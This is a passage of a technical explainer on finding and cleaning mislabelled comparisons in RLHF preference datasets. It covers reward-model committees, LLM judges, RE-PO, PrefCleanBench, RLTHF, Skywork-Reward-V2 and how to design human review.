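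Existing reward models can also be used as a committee. Yeh and Li took six from the top of a public leaderboard and counted a vote against a label whenever a model scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one. They tried flagging labels that all six models voted against, and labels that at least four did. If each model is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority rule catches 90% of wrong labels and flags 1.7% of correct ones, while the unanimous rule flags almost no correct labels but catches only 26% of wrong ones. Real committees will do worse because models share errors, and three of these six were versions of the same base model, Gemma-2-27B.

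The third detector is an LLM judge. Yeh and Li asked GPT-4o to score both responses from 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy and level of detail, and flagged the label if the rejected response scored higher. They put the two responses in random order because LLM judges can favour a position. This stops the bias from always helping the chosen response, but the order can still determine which response scores higher when the two are close. Scoring each pair in both orders and averaging the results is safer but takes twice as many calls to the judge. Asking about "level of detail" may also favour longer answers.

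All three methods take little money or computing time. For the 160,800 training comparisons in Anthropic's dataset, Yeh and Li put the cost of the LLM judge at about $350. The committee needed less than six hours on four high-end GPUs, and the eight reward-gap models needed less than 16 hours.

### RE-PO and label weights

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, built the check into training. Their method resembles Dawid and Skene's, except that the language model being trained takes the place of the other annotators, so one label per comparison is enough. It repeats three steps:

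1. Calculate a weight w for each label, which is the probability that it is correct.
2. Train the model towards the label with weight w and towards the opposite label with weight 1 − w.
3. Set each annotator's reliability η to the average weight of their labels.

The weight is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

where p is the model's probability that the recorded winner is really preferred. In the DPO version, the log-odds of w are simply the gap plus log(η/(1 − η)). For an annotator with a reliability of 0.9, the second term is 2.2, so the weight stays above one half until the gap falls below −2.2.

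In one example, the prompt asked only for the number, from 1 to 14, of the topic that fit a text about a South Korean film. Both responses began with the right number, 13. The rejected one then added a short explanation, while the chosen one invented and answered many further questions, some of them wrongly. RE-PO gave this label a weight of 0.037, so training pushed the model almost entirely towards the rejected response. If the reliability was still at its starting value of 0.9, the model's probability for the recorded preference must have been only 0.4%. Cao and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such low weights are justified.

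They also trained models on MultiPref, whose training data come from 227 annotators. On AlpacaEval 2, a test scored by an LLM judge, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1%, and that of Mistral-7B from 28.8% to 31.8%. Their largest gain with DPO was 7.0 points, on another dataset, but only with a starting reliability of 0.9. The three other values they tried gave gains of 2.4 to 2.9 points.

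The reliability estimates closely followed the true values when the researchers randomly flipped labels in a dataset. However, random flips are the easiest errors to detect because they follow no pattern the model could learn. Cao and colleagues warn that the method could give wrong labels high weights if the starting model has badly wrong preferences.

### Scoring comparisons the model has not seen

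A reward model should not be used to check a label it was trained on, because training pulls the model towards that label. Suppose a label is wrong, and a model that wasn't trained on it scores the chosen response 2 points below the rejected one. If training on that label moves the chosen response to 1 point above the rejected one, the label no longer looks suspect.

The usual solution is to divide the dataset into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every part has been scored. Comparisons with the same prompt should stay in the same part, or the model may learn the answer from a near-copy. Yeh and Li instead scored the data their eight models had trained on. The models saw each comparison only once in training, which limits memorisation, but the reward-gap method might have performed better with held-out scores. RE-PO has a similar weakness, since it trains on the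 labels it is weighing.

Held-out scoring does not help with errors that run through the whole dataset. If annotators often choose the longer response without reading, all five models will learn to favour longer responses. Noisy labels can also make this bias worse. When Wu swapped half the labels in Anthropic's data, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A detector trained on such data will tend to flag correct labels where the shorter response won.

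An outside model avoids the dataset's own biases but has others. It may also have been trained on the dataset's labels, since developers often train reward models on public preference data. A manager checking a public dataset should therefore look at what each outside model was trained on.

### Close calls and confident contradictions

A gap near zero means that the model scores the two responses about equally, while a large negative gap means that it scores the one the annotator rejected much higher. Both can put a comparison near the bottom of the ranking, but they need to be handled differently.

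The table converts three gaps to probabilities with the logistic function. The third column applies the RE-PO formula with a reliability of 0.9, meaning one label in ten is reversed.

| Average gap | Model's probability for the recorded winner | Probability that the label is correct | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 92% | 99% | Keep it, and spot-check a random sample of similar labels |
| −0.2 | 45% | 88% | Get more human labels, or treat it as a near tie |
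| −3 | 5% | 31% | Ask a reviewer to look for a slip, a factual error or something the model missed |

For the close call, the model's output lowers the probability that the label is correct only slightly, from 90% to 88%. The gap of −3 is much stronger evidence that the label is wrong, but nearly a third of such labels would still be correct.

Flagging a fixed share of the dataset can mix labels that the models contradict with labels that they support only weakly. If the models contradict 10% of labels and the manager flags the 30% with the lowest gaps, two thirds of the flagged labels have positive gaps. Flipping those would replace them with labels that the models rate as less likely. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports that most pairs show only a weak preference, so many gaps lie close to zero, and a cut-off at zero would flag a different set if the model changed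 slightly.

A fixed cut-off such as −3 is unreliable too, because reward models use different scales. Luo and colleagues note that gaps also grow during training, so the same cut-off flags more and more labels. They divide each gap by a robust standard deviation, which is 1.4826 times the median distance from the median gap. A gap of −3 becomes −2 if this deviation is 1.5, and −0.5 if it is 6. Their training method then keeps labels with mildly negative scaled gaps at full weight, reduces the weight of those with more negative gaps, and can reverse those with the most negative gaps.

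Standardised gaps can rank labels, but they are no longer log-odds. Before reading raw gaps as probabilities, a manager needs to compare them with new human labels. If the model is well calibrated, about 5% of new annotators will choose the recorded winner on comparisons with a gap of −3.

### PrefCleanBench

Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods in their benchmark PrefCleanBench. They used Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, which have between 8,677 and 160,800 training comparisons each. For every method and dataset, they cleaned the data, trained Llama3-8B on the chosen responses and then applied DPO. A reward model outside the committee scored the resulting models' answers. GPT-4o also compared each model's answers to 200 test prompts with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data.

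Eight of the methods either remove the comparisons flagged by one of the three detectors described above or flip their labels. The committee is used under both voting rules. Two others keep only 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or diversity. The last three use instruction-following difficulty, which measures how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response. The table gives the average reward.

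| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| LLM judge, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| LLM judge, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Unanimous committee, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
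| Unanimous committee, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Complex prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Diverse prompts | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |
| Difficulty of chosen response, remove | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| Difficulty gap, remove | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 |
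| Difficulty gap, flip | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 |

Removing labels that most of the committee disagreed with gave the highest reward on all four datasets. On Anthropic-HH, it raised the average reward from 6.001 to 7.287. The LLM judge was less dependable, and removing the labels it flagged on HelpSteer2 lowered the average reward from 6.509 to 5.657. That judge was a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and current models may do better.

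Removing flagged comparisons worked better than flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 direct tests. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons that the committee majority had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many of the flagged comparisons had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Flipping a label cannot repair a bad prompt, and some of the flagged labels were correct. Flipping can still work when the detector is accurate enough, as the developers of the Skywork reward models found.

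The largest difference was on PKU-SafeRLHF, where removing the labels that a majority of the six models opposed gave a score of 8.478 and flipping them gave 3.179. This is hard to interpret because removing only the labels that all six models opposed gave 3.273, although the majority rule removes those same labels and more. It is hard to see why removing the smaller set would halve the score when removing the larger set raised it by a third. The scores have no error bars, so chance differences between training runs may partly explain this.

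Yeh and Li suggest that committees did better because they remove pairs in which both responses are harmful. By their account, a single judge has to pick one response, so it keeps about half of these pairs, while a committee splits its votes and is more likely to remove them. The voting rule does not support this explanation. The committee removes a pair only if at least four of its six models oppose the label. If the models vote at random, that happens 34% of the time, so the committee would keep more of these pairs than the judge.

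In experiments beyond the main one, removal by majority vote raised average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm. Across five base models, it always helped on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but it lowered the reward in 5 of 10 cases on the other two datasets.

Better training results do not show that a method found the wrong labels. Keeping only 6,000 complex prompts discards about 96% of Anthropic-HH without checking any labels, yet it raised the average reward to 6.720. Yeh and Li acknowledge that their benchmark cannot measure how many wrong labels a method catches or how many correct ones it flags, because nobody knows which labels are wrong.

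### Whether the scoring favours reward models

Using average reward to evaluate data cleaning may bias the results in favour of cleaning by reward models. The committee of reward models keeps comparisons whose winning answers it scores highly, so a model trained on them learns to write similar answers. Another reward model that scores answers in a similar way will then rate them highly, even if people would not.

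GPT-4o's judgements give partial support to this concern. The measure was the share of prompts on which the new model's answer won or tied.

| Win or tie (%) | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee majority, remove | 70.5 | 65.0 | 77.0 | 75.0 |
| LLM judge, remove | 49.0 | 67.5 | 73.0 | 47.0 |
| Complex prompts | 76.0 | 63.5 | 78.0 | 55.0 |

The majority committee had the highest average reward on every dataset. It ranked first in GPT-4o's evaluation only on HelpSteer2, though some of the differences are within the margin of error (about 6 points for 200 prompts). The reward model's scores may therefore exaggerate the committee's lead.

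However, GPT-4o was also the LLM judge used for cleaning, so any bias should have favoured that method. It still rated the committee higher on three of the four datasets. The committee's benefit is therefore unlikely to come only from the scoring.

Counting ties as successes also makes every method look better. Two equally good models would each score 60% if one comparison in five were a tie. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's choices with those of humans on 50 Anthropic-HH examples and found high agreement, but a larger human evaluation of several cleaning methods would be more convincing.

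### Noise estimates for public datasets

Some researchers use detectors to estimate how many labels in a dataset are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports such estimates, including 39% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

| Dataset | Labels examined | Labels flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
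| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The researchers used Cleanlab, an open-source program that compares each label with a model's predictions. For each type of label, Cleanlab calculates how confident the model usually is when that label is present. It flags a label as suspect when the model's confidence in a different label is at least the usual level for that different label. The researchers estimated noise as the share of labels flagged. Nobody checked whether the flagged labels were wrong, and the researchers do not name the model they used.

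Their method also labels single responses as good or bad instead of comparing two. The 321,600 labels for HH-RLHF are exactly twice the 160,800 training comparisons that Yeh and Li list, which suggests that each chosen response counted as good and each rejected one as bad. But a chosen response is only better than its alternative. If both are good, a model can reasonably contradict the "bad" label on the rejected one even though the annotator chose correctly.

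Suppose every comparison is correct, responses are paired at random, and a model measures each response's quality perfectly. A response that is better than 60% of the others will win 60% of its comparisons. Given that response alone, the model should predict a win, and will be wrong 40% of the time. Averaged over all responses, the best possible predictions contradict 25% of the labels, even though every label is correct. Cleanlab would flag fewer than 25%, because it flags only the more confident contradictions.

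If a model can barely predict the labels, its usual confidence falls to about 50%, and Cleanlab flags close to half of them. The 47.77% for SHP is therefore about what a model with almost no information would produce. The figures for HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF are low because these datasets contain direct ratings of each response, which are easier for a model to predict. Predictable labels can still be wrong, because a model can also learn a habit that annotators share.

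Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, found that an outside reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the preferences in four public datasets. One of these was UltraFeedback, where Cleanlab, a different check, flagged only 6% of labels. The researchers suggest that some of the disagreements came from nearly identical responses.

These percentages measure disagreement with a particular model. To turn them into an error rate, a project would need people to check a random sample of labels, including some the model did not flag.

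### Hard cases and minority views

Critics object that cleaning removes difficult comparisons and the opinions of minorities. Even a perfect model can lead to the removal of minority opinions. If 20% of people prefer response B, an accurate reward model gives their labels a gap of log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. A cut-off at zero flags all of these labels, although nobody made a mistake. Removing them makes it look as if everyone prefers A. A cut-off of −2 would keep them but still flag the labels of a 5% minority, whose gap is −2.94.

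RE-PO discounts single labels less. With a reliability of 0.9, a label from the 20% minority keeps a weight of 0.69. But like Dawid and Skene's model, it can treat an annotator who often holds minority views as one who labels at random. If that annotator's estimated reliability falls to 0.5, the same label has a weight of 0.2, so training pushes the model mostly toward the opposite label.

Some researchers define such views as errors. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to correct a larger, noisy set. It gives the example of annotators who value emotional validation and so depart from the "true preference". With this method, whoever supplies the trusted labels decides which tastes count as noise. Yeh and Li also acknowledge that automatic cleaning can remove minority viewpoints.

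The evidence for cleaning is that many flagged comparisons are of little use, like the HelpSteer2 prompts without a clear request. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) supports this. It trained reward models separately on the half of the comparisons in Anthropic's data with the lowest loss, the half with the highest loss and the half whose loss varied most. The models learned fastest and generalised best from the low-loss half. However, low-loss comparisons are already easy for models to predict, so the result doesn't show that the other labels were wrong.

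Removing difficult comparisons can also make the trained model worse. When Yeh and Li used the reward gap to remove 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of UltraFeedback, average reward fell at every step, from 4.109 with the uncleaned data to 3.992 at 10% and 3.731 at 40%. On the other datasets, the results rose and fell with no clear pattern. None of these experiments measured how well the trained models served people with minority preferences, and the average score could rise even if the models served those people worse.

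Before deleting anything, managers can check whether the flags are concentrated on a few annotators, topics or types of response. Such a concentration may be due to a careless annotator or a faulty instruction, but it may also reflect a group with different tastes. Djuhera and colleagues found that filtering on the reward gap or on prompt quality alone was not enough, and they combined several signals to build their own dataset.

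### Testing an LLM judge before use

A project should compare an LLM judge with its own annotators before relying on the judge. Since the annotators also disagree with one another, several tests check whether the judge could replace one of them without making the group less consistent.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) removes one annotator at a time and checks whether the LLM judge agrees with the others about as well as that person did. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) replaces one person at a time with the model and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. This second test requires at least 80 items. GPT-4o mini passed it on film ratings, where alpha was 0.199 with or without the model. It failed on judging whether political statements were true. Alpha rose slightly, from 0.098 to 0.100, but the result varied too much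 between samples to show that the model was equivalent to a person.

This test has two weaknesses for preference data. It checks for equality, so it can also fail a judge that agrees with annotators better than they agree with each other. Also, replacing one person in a large group changes alpha very little. On the political statements, even replacing one person with random labels lowered alpha only from 0.098 to 0.090.

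Both tests also require the same people to label every item, which is rare in long projects. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Collect at least three human labels for each of about 100 comparisons, and have the judge label them too.
2. Draw a random sample of the same size with replacement, and pick three human labels for each comparison.
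3. Calculate alpha for these labels, then replace one label per comparison with the judge's and calculate it again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The judge passes if alpha stays within the permitted loss in at least 95% of the samples.

By default, the permitted loss is 10% of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). Suppose annotators agree 73% of the time and alpha is 0.46. The permitted loss is then 0.054, so alpha must stay above 0.406. With three labels per comparison, two of the three pairs include the judge's label, so the judge's own alpha with the annotators must be at least (3 × 0.406 − 0.46) / 2 = 0.38, which corresponds to 69% agreement. To pass reliably on 100 comparisons, a judge needs to agree with the annotators somewhat more often than that.

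Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%). When each model used the best of five prompting methods, they passed in 95 (47%). The result depended mainly on the task, so a judge that passed on one kind of comparison should be tested again before it is used on another. A manager who tries several prompts should run the final test on new comparisons, because an unsuitable judge has up to a 5% chance of passing one test but up to a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests.

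The researchers recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that level there is too little agreement for the judge to match. A judge can also pass the test while matching a smaller group of annotators poorly. If each annotator's group is known, the project can run the test separately for each group. No version of the test can detect a bias that the judge and the annotators share, such as a preference for long answers.

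A judge that passes is roughly as useful as one more annotator. If it agrees with people 73% of the time, it will contradict 27% of their labels, as another person would, and the test does not show whether the judge or the label is right in those cases.

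## Combining models and human reviewers

In Anthropic's dataset, an LLM judge that contradicts 27% of the labels would flag about 43,000 comparisons. Rechecking them all by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 1,450 hours. A project with less time than that has to decide which labels people should review, which a model can settle, and what reviewers should see while they work.

### RLTHF

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start from unlabelled comparisons and spend human labels only where a language model has probably gone wrong. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The method has five steps:

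1. A language model labels every comparison, using a short description of the task and of what makes a response good.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and calculate its reward gap for every comparison.
3. They sort the comparisons by gap. The resulting curve has two sharp bends, an "elbow" near the top and a "knee" near the bottom.
4. They trust the labels above the elbow, flip those with very negative gaps, and have people label comparisons that lie between the flipped labels and the knee.
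5. They train a new reward model on the human labels and the more trustworthy model labels, and sort the comparisons again.

The cut-off for flipping a label is the elbow's gap with its sign reversed, because the reward model's scores contradict labels below this point as strongly as they support labels above the elbow. The table gives an example with the elbow at 2 and the knee at −0.5.

| Reward gap | Treatment |
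|---|---|
| Above 2 | Keep the model's label and train on it |
| −0.5 to 2 | Keep the label, but leave those nearest the knee out of training |
| −2 to −0.5 | Have people label these, starting at −2, until the round's budget runs out |
| Below −2 | Flip the label automatically |

Xu and colleagues ran the procedure on a random quarter of each dataset. In each round, people labelled 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole dataset. Each human label went into the training data four times so that the far more numerous model labels would not outweigh it. After six or seven rounds, the last reward model labelled the entire dataset. People therefore labelled 6% of Anthropic's dataset (about 9,700 labels) and 7% of OpenAI's Reddit summaries (about 6,500).

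On new comparisons from Anthropic's data, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6%. On the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then used DPO to train language models on the finished labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared these models' answers to 4,000 test prompts with answers from the model before preference training.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, Anthropic's data | Win rate, summaries |
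|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random comparisons | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels throughout | 55.7% | 60.2% |

No annotator took part in the experiment behind these results, which appear better than full human annotation at a sixteenth of the price. The "human" labels came from the existing datasets, but Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the original labels and flipped every label that disagreed with its predictions. This changed 25% of Anthropic's labels and 20% of those for the summaries. They treated the resulting labels as the truth. Because these labels all agree with that reward model, another reward model can learn them much more easily than it could learn the choices of real people. The experiment shows that a few well-chosen labels are enough to recover a reward model's predictions, but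 not that 6% of the labels from real annotators would be enough to recover the annotators' preferences.

The researchers made the change because they believed that many of the original labels were wrong. DPO on the flipped labels beat DPO on the original ones, by 55.7% to 51.0% on Anthropic's data and 60.2% to 59.4% on the summaries, but the judge was another model.

Real annotators would also make mistakes, and RLTHF gives them the comparisons where mistakes are most likely. In OpenAI's summarisation project, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons. If they were equally reliable, each picked the more popular answer about 77% of the time. At that rate, nearly a quarter of the human labels could be wrong, and each wrong label would enter the training data four times.

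In an ablation, accuracy depended heavily on these settings. Starting from GPT-4o mini's labels on Anthropic's data, the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. With the same number of human labels, but without the repetition and without leaving out the labels near the knee, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as the 75.7% reached with no human labels.

### Which reviews are worth paying for

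A review is worth doing only if its result could change what happens to the label. The two doubtful labels in the earlier table have reward gaps of −0.2 and −3. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time on both, and the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's.

| | Gap of −0.2 | Gap of −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Label correct before review | 88% | 31% |
| Label correct if the reviewer supports it | 97% | 64% |
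| Label correct if the reviewer opposes it | 65% | 10% |
| Best choice without a review | Keep: right 88% of the time | Flip: right 69% of the time |
| Best choice with one review | Keep: right 88% of the time | Follow the reviewer: right 80% of the time |

A single review of the close call doesn't help, because the label is probably right even if the reviewer objects. Always following the reviewer would make the data worse. Two reviews help a little, since flipping the label only when both reviewers oppose it raises the chance of a correct result to 92%. On the other label, a single review adds 11 percentage points. Reviewers' time is therefore best used on labels that a model firmly contradicts, and a project that sends out close calls should plan for several reviews of each. If the comparison is contested, those reviews will show the disagreement but not resolve it.

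Later work on routing, which means assigning each comparison to a person or a model, supports the same priority. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, follow a 2025 scheme by Miranda and colleagues in which people label selected comparisons and a model labels the rest. A small language model predicts the probability p that a particular user would prefer the first response. Three larger models make the same prediction, and μ is their average. The expected squared error of the small model's label is

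μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If the small model is undecided (p = 0.5), the score is 0.25 whatever the larger models predict. If all the models predict 0.9, the score is 0.09. If the small model predicts 0.9 and the larger ones predict 0.3, the score is 0.57. Ranking by this score puts comparisons where the small model is confident but probably wrong first, whereas many older selection methods choose those where a model is least certain.

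With the new method and human labels for 20% of comparisons, a language model trained on the mixture recovered 75% to 86% of the improvement from using correct labels throughout. Choosing comparisons by the small model's uncertainty recovered 40% to 49%, and an older method called BAL-PM recovered 50% to 59%. In absolute terms, the new method beat BAL-PM by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 100-point scale. The "human" labels also did not come from people, because the users were invented profiles with synthetic preferences.

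Routing also determines whose preferences a dataset records accurately. Ding and colleagues let a developer give extra weight to a chosen group, or to users whose preferences the model predicts badly. When they doubled the weight of a random tenth of the users, that tenth received more than a third of the human labels. Label accuracy rose by 9 to 10 points for the chosen group, but fell on average and for the worst-served users. Routing rules that ignore users also favour some people over others, though unintentionally.

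In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a fixed budget between collecting correct answers and collecting human preferences among AI outputs, and prove that their method is optimal for large samples. The method assumes there is a correct answer to estimate, so it suits factual tasks better than matters of taste.

Under any routing scheme, human reviewers should also check a random sample of the labels that the scheme did not send to them. If they find errors in 5% of 300 such labels, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points.

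### Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which people labeled new data over roughly nine months. Skywork AI collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and tried to separate the good labels from the bad. People verified a small set of "gold" labels, and language models produced a larger set of "silver" labels. The reward models trained on the silver labels, and the gold labels served as a test and as examples for the language models.

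Before anyone judged a comparison, a language model wrote a description of it, covering the type of task, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was, what a good response should offer, and a guideline for that case. Humans checked 500 descriptions and found that the task type was correct in 96% of them and the judgment of objectivity in 87%.

The first stage ran for eight rounds, each with three steps:

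1. Train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold comparison, search the unverified pool for comparisons with similar prompts and descriptions, and take more of them where the reward model did badly.
3. Have several language models label the new comparisons, with similar gold comparisons in the prompt as examples. Each model answers several times, and a program combines the answers within and then across models.

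The number of similar comparisons retrieved in step 2 depends on p, the reward model's probability for the gold label. If p is 0.5 or less, the reward model has made a mistake and the program retrieves eight. Otherwise it retrieves 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which gives four at p = 0.6, two at p = 0.8 and one at p = 0.95. RLTHF sends the doubtful comparisons to people, while Skywork's method looks for others like them, so one human label on a difficult case can influence up to eight model labels.

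The second stage used no human labour. It checked the tens of millions of remaining comparisons with two reward models: the best one from the first stage and one trained only on gold labels. It kept a label if the gold-trained model agreed with it and either the other reward model or the language models did too. In the end, 26 million comparisons remained.

Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, took part. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. Over nine months that comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than half a percent of the final dataset.

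Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured each kind of label's contribution in the first round by the average score on a set of reward-model benchmarks. Filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points, which may be due to chance. The benefit of human review depended heavily on the resources available to the annotators.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
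| No human review | 71.0 | |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The model-written description and guideline as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Search engines and AI assistants too, under the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three sets of labels covered different comparisons. The researchers checked beforehand that reward models trained on each set scored within 0.6 points of each other, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided review could be chance. The 3.2-point gain is too large to be chance.

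The protocol required annotators to look up facts in a search engine and to have an AI assistant run code, but they had to make the final decision themselves. About three quarters of the comparisons had objective answers, and annotators worked on those first. They discarded comparisons they could not decide. The aids therefore helped mostly with questions that can be looked up or tested, and the result is little evidence of whether they would improve judgements of tone. The benchmarks measure the same skills. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that detailed guidelines may suppress minority preferences.

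The 0.1-point result for models alone may be out of date because it comes from the first round, before the project had access to its strongest judges. By the end, all of the language models combined scored 86.0 on seven benchmarks, about the same as Skywork's best standard reward model.

### When flipping labels works

The Skywork researchers also tried reversing the labels of rejected comparisons instead of discarding them, which helped in every round. But on PrefCleanBench, removing flagged comparisons beat flipping them in 16 of 20 tests. Another experiment by Liu, Zeng and colleagues explains much of the difference. They repeated the eight rounds using only language models and a reward model as filters, without human examples.

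| Average score after eight rounds | Rejected comparisons removed | Rejected comparisons flipped |
|---|---|---|
| With human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Models only | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Unfiltered data scored 72.2, so filtering by models alone eventually helped. But flipping added 4.0 points with human guidance and only 0.3 without it. In the first seven rounds of the model-only version, flipping usually made the result slightly worse.

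To check the second stage, people reviewed random samples of the labels that different reward models would have kept or flipped, and judged whether each decision was right.

| Reward models used as the filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, Llama 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Older Skywork model, Gemma 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models together | 71% | 60% |
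| Best model from the eight rounds | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained only on gold labels | 84% | 88% |
| Both new models together | 86% | 92% |

When the two new models are the filter, 8% of the flipped labels are wrong, which makes them more accurate than the kept labels. With the older models, about 40% of the flipped labels are wrong, and adding them lowers the dataset's quality. Removing a comparison instead of flipping its label loses some data but cannot introduce a new error. It is therefore sensible to flip labels only when human reviewers find, in a sample, that the flipped labels are at least as accurate as the kept ones. If reviewers check 200 flipped labels and find 92% correct, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

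The risk of flipping a label also depends on whether a person or a machine made it. Skywork put every comparison with an original human label into the first stage, so the automatic flips in the second stage mostly reversed machine labels. Three of the four PrefCleanBench datasets contain human labels, and flipping those can reverse a sincere minority preference. The Skywork researchers say they did not examine their flipped comparisons thoroughly and that some may contain unrepresentative judgements.

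### Reviewers who see the model's answer

Skywork's annotators saw a model's description as they worked, and for many objective questions a language model had already marked each response as correct or incorrect. It seems efficient to show reviewers a model's verdict and ask them to confirm or correct it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this approach in a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance.

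In one study, 410 crowdworkers tagged quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism" about vaccines. Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. Some annotators worked unaided. Others saw a list of tags suggested by a language model, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or a form with the suggested tags already highlighted.

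| New York quotes, GPT-4 suggestions | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| Share of GPT-4's tags that the majority also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| Share that all five annotators chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's measured performance (F1, maximum 1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Annotators with suggestions did not work faster, though part of the extra time probably went on a question only they had to answer, about how useful the suggestions were. They felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed the comprehension checks about as often as those without suggestions. Their labels moved strongly towards the model's. The tag for people who base vaccine decisions on data applied to 4 quotes without suggestions and 19 with them, so a reader of the second set would get a different picture of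 what people in New York had said.

Some of this change may be an improvement. An annotator with 20 possible tags can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may draw attention to a tag that fits. A preference comparison has only two options, which leaves less to overlook, so the effect may be smaller. Nobody in the experiment compared AI responses, and experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. The more serious problem is that researchers can no longer use the labels to check whether the suggestions were good. GPT-4's measured performance rose by 0.32 even though its answers were the same.

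The same thing could happen in preference data. Suppose two reviewers and a model judge the same comparisons separately, and each pair agrees 73% of the time. If the reviewers then see the model's choice, and each accepts it without judging for themselves on a random half of the comparisons, they will agree with the model 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 86.5% of the time. Their agreement with each other will rise to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73 = 80%, and kappa will rise from 0.46 to 0.60, even though they are paying less attention.

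Skywork's own evaluation may contain this bias. On objective comparisons, labels from language models with human-verified examples matched the gold labels 93% of the time, while labels from people without AI tools matched 81%. But the annotators who made the gold labels had AI tools, so the test favours methods that use AI. The models may still be better at checking facts and code, but this comparison can't show by how much.

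Reviewers should therefore judge each comparison blind, with the existing label, the model's label, the reward gap and the reason for the flag hidden, and the two responses shown in a fresh random order. The queue should also include some unflagged comparisons, so that reviewers can't assume every comparison was flagged. Once reviewers have recorded a choice, the software can show them the model's argument or a fact it found, and let them change their answer. This keeps the benefit that Skywork found in search tools and assistants. The project should store both answers but use only the first to measure agreement or test an LLM judge. Schroeder and colleagues did not test this two-step procedure, but it follows from their result that people who have seen a suggestion no longer give an independent opinion. Telling reviewers that a suggestion comes from AI is not enough, since annotators who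 were told this still adopted most of the suggested tags.

### When judges share an error

Blind review stops judges from copying each other, but they can still make the same mistake. Suppose a label is 70% likely to be right, and two judges, each correct 80% of the time, both approve it. If their errors are independent, each approval multiplies the odds that the label is right by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds rise from 2.3 to 37, making the label 97% likely to be right. But if the label favors the longer response, and both judges approve any label that does, they would have approved it whether it was right or wrong, so it is still only 70% likely to be right.

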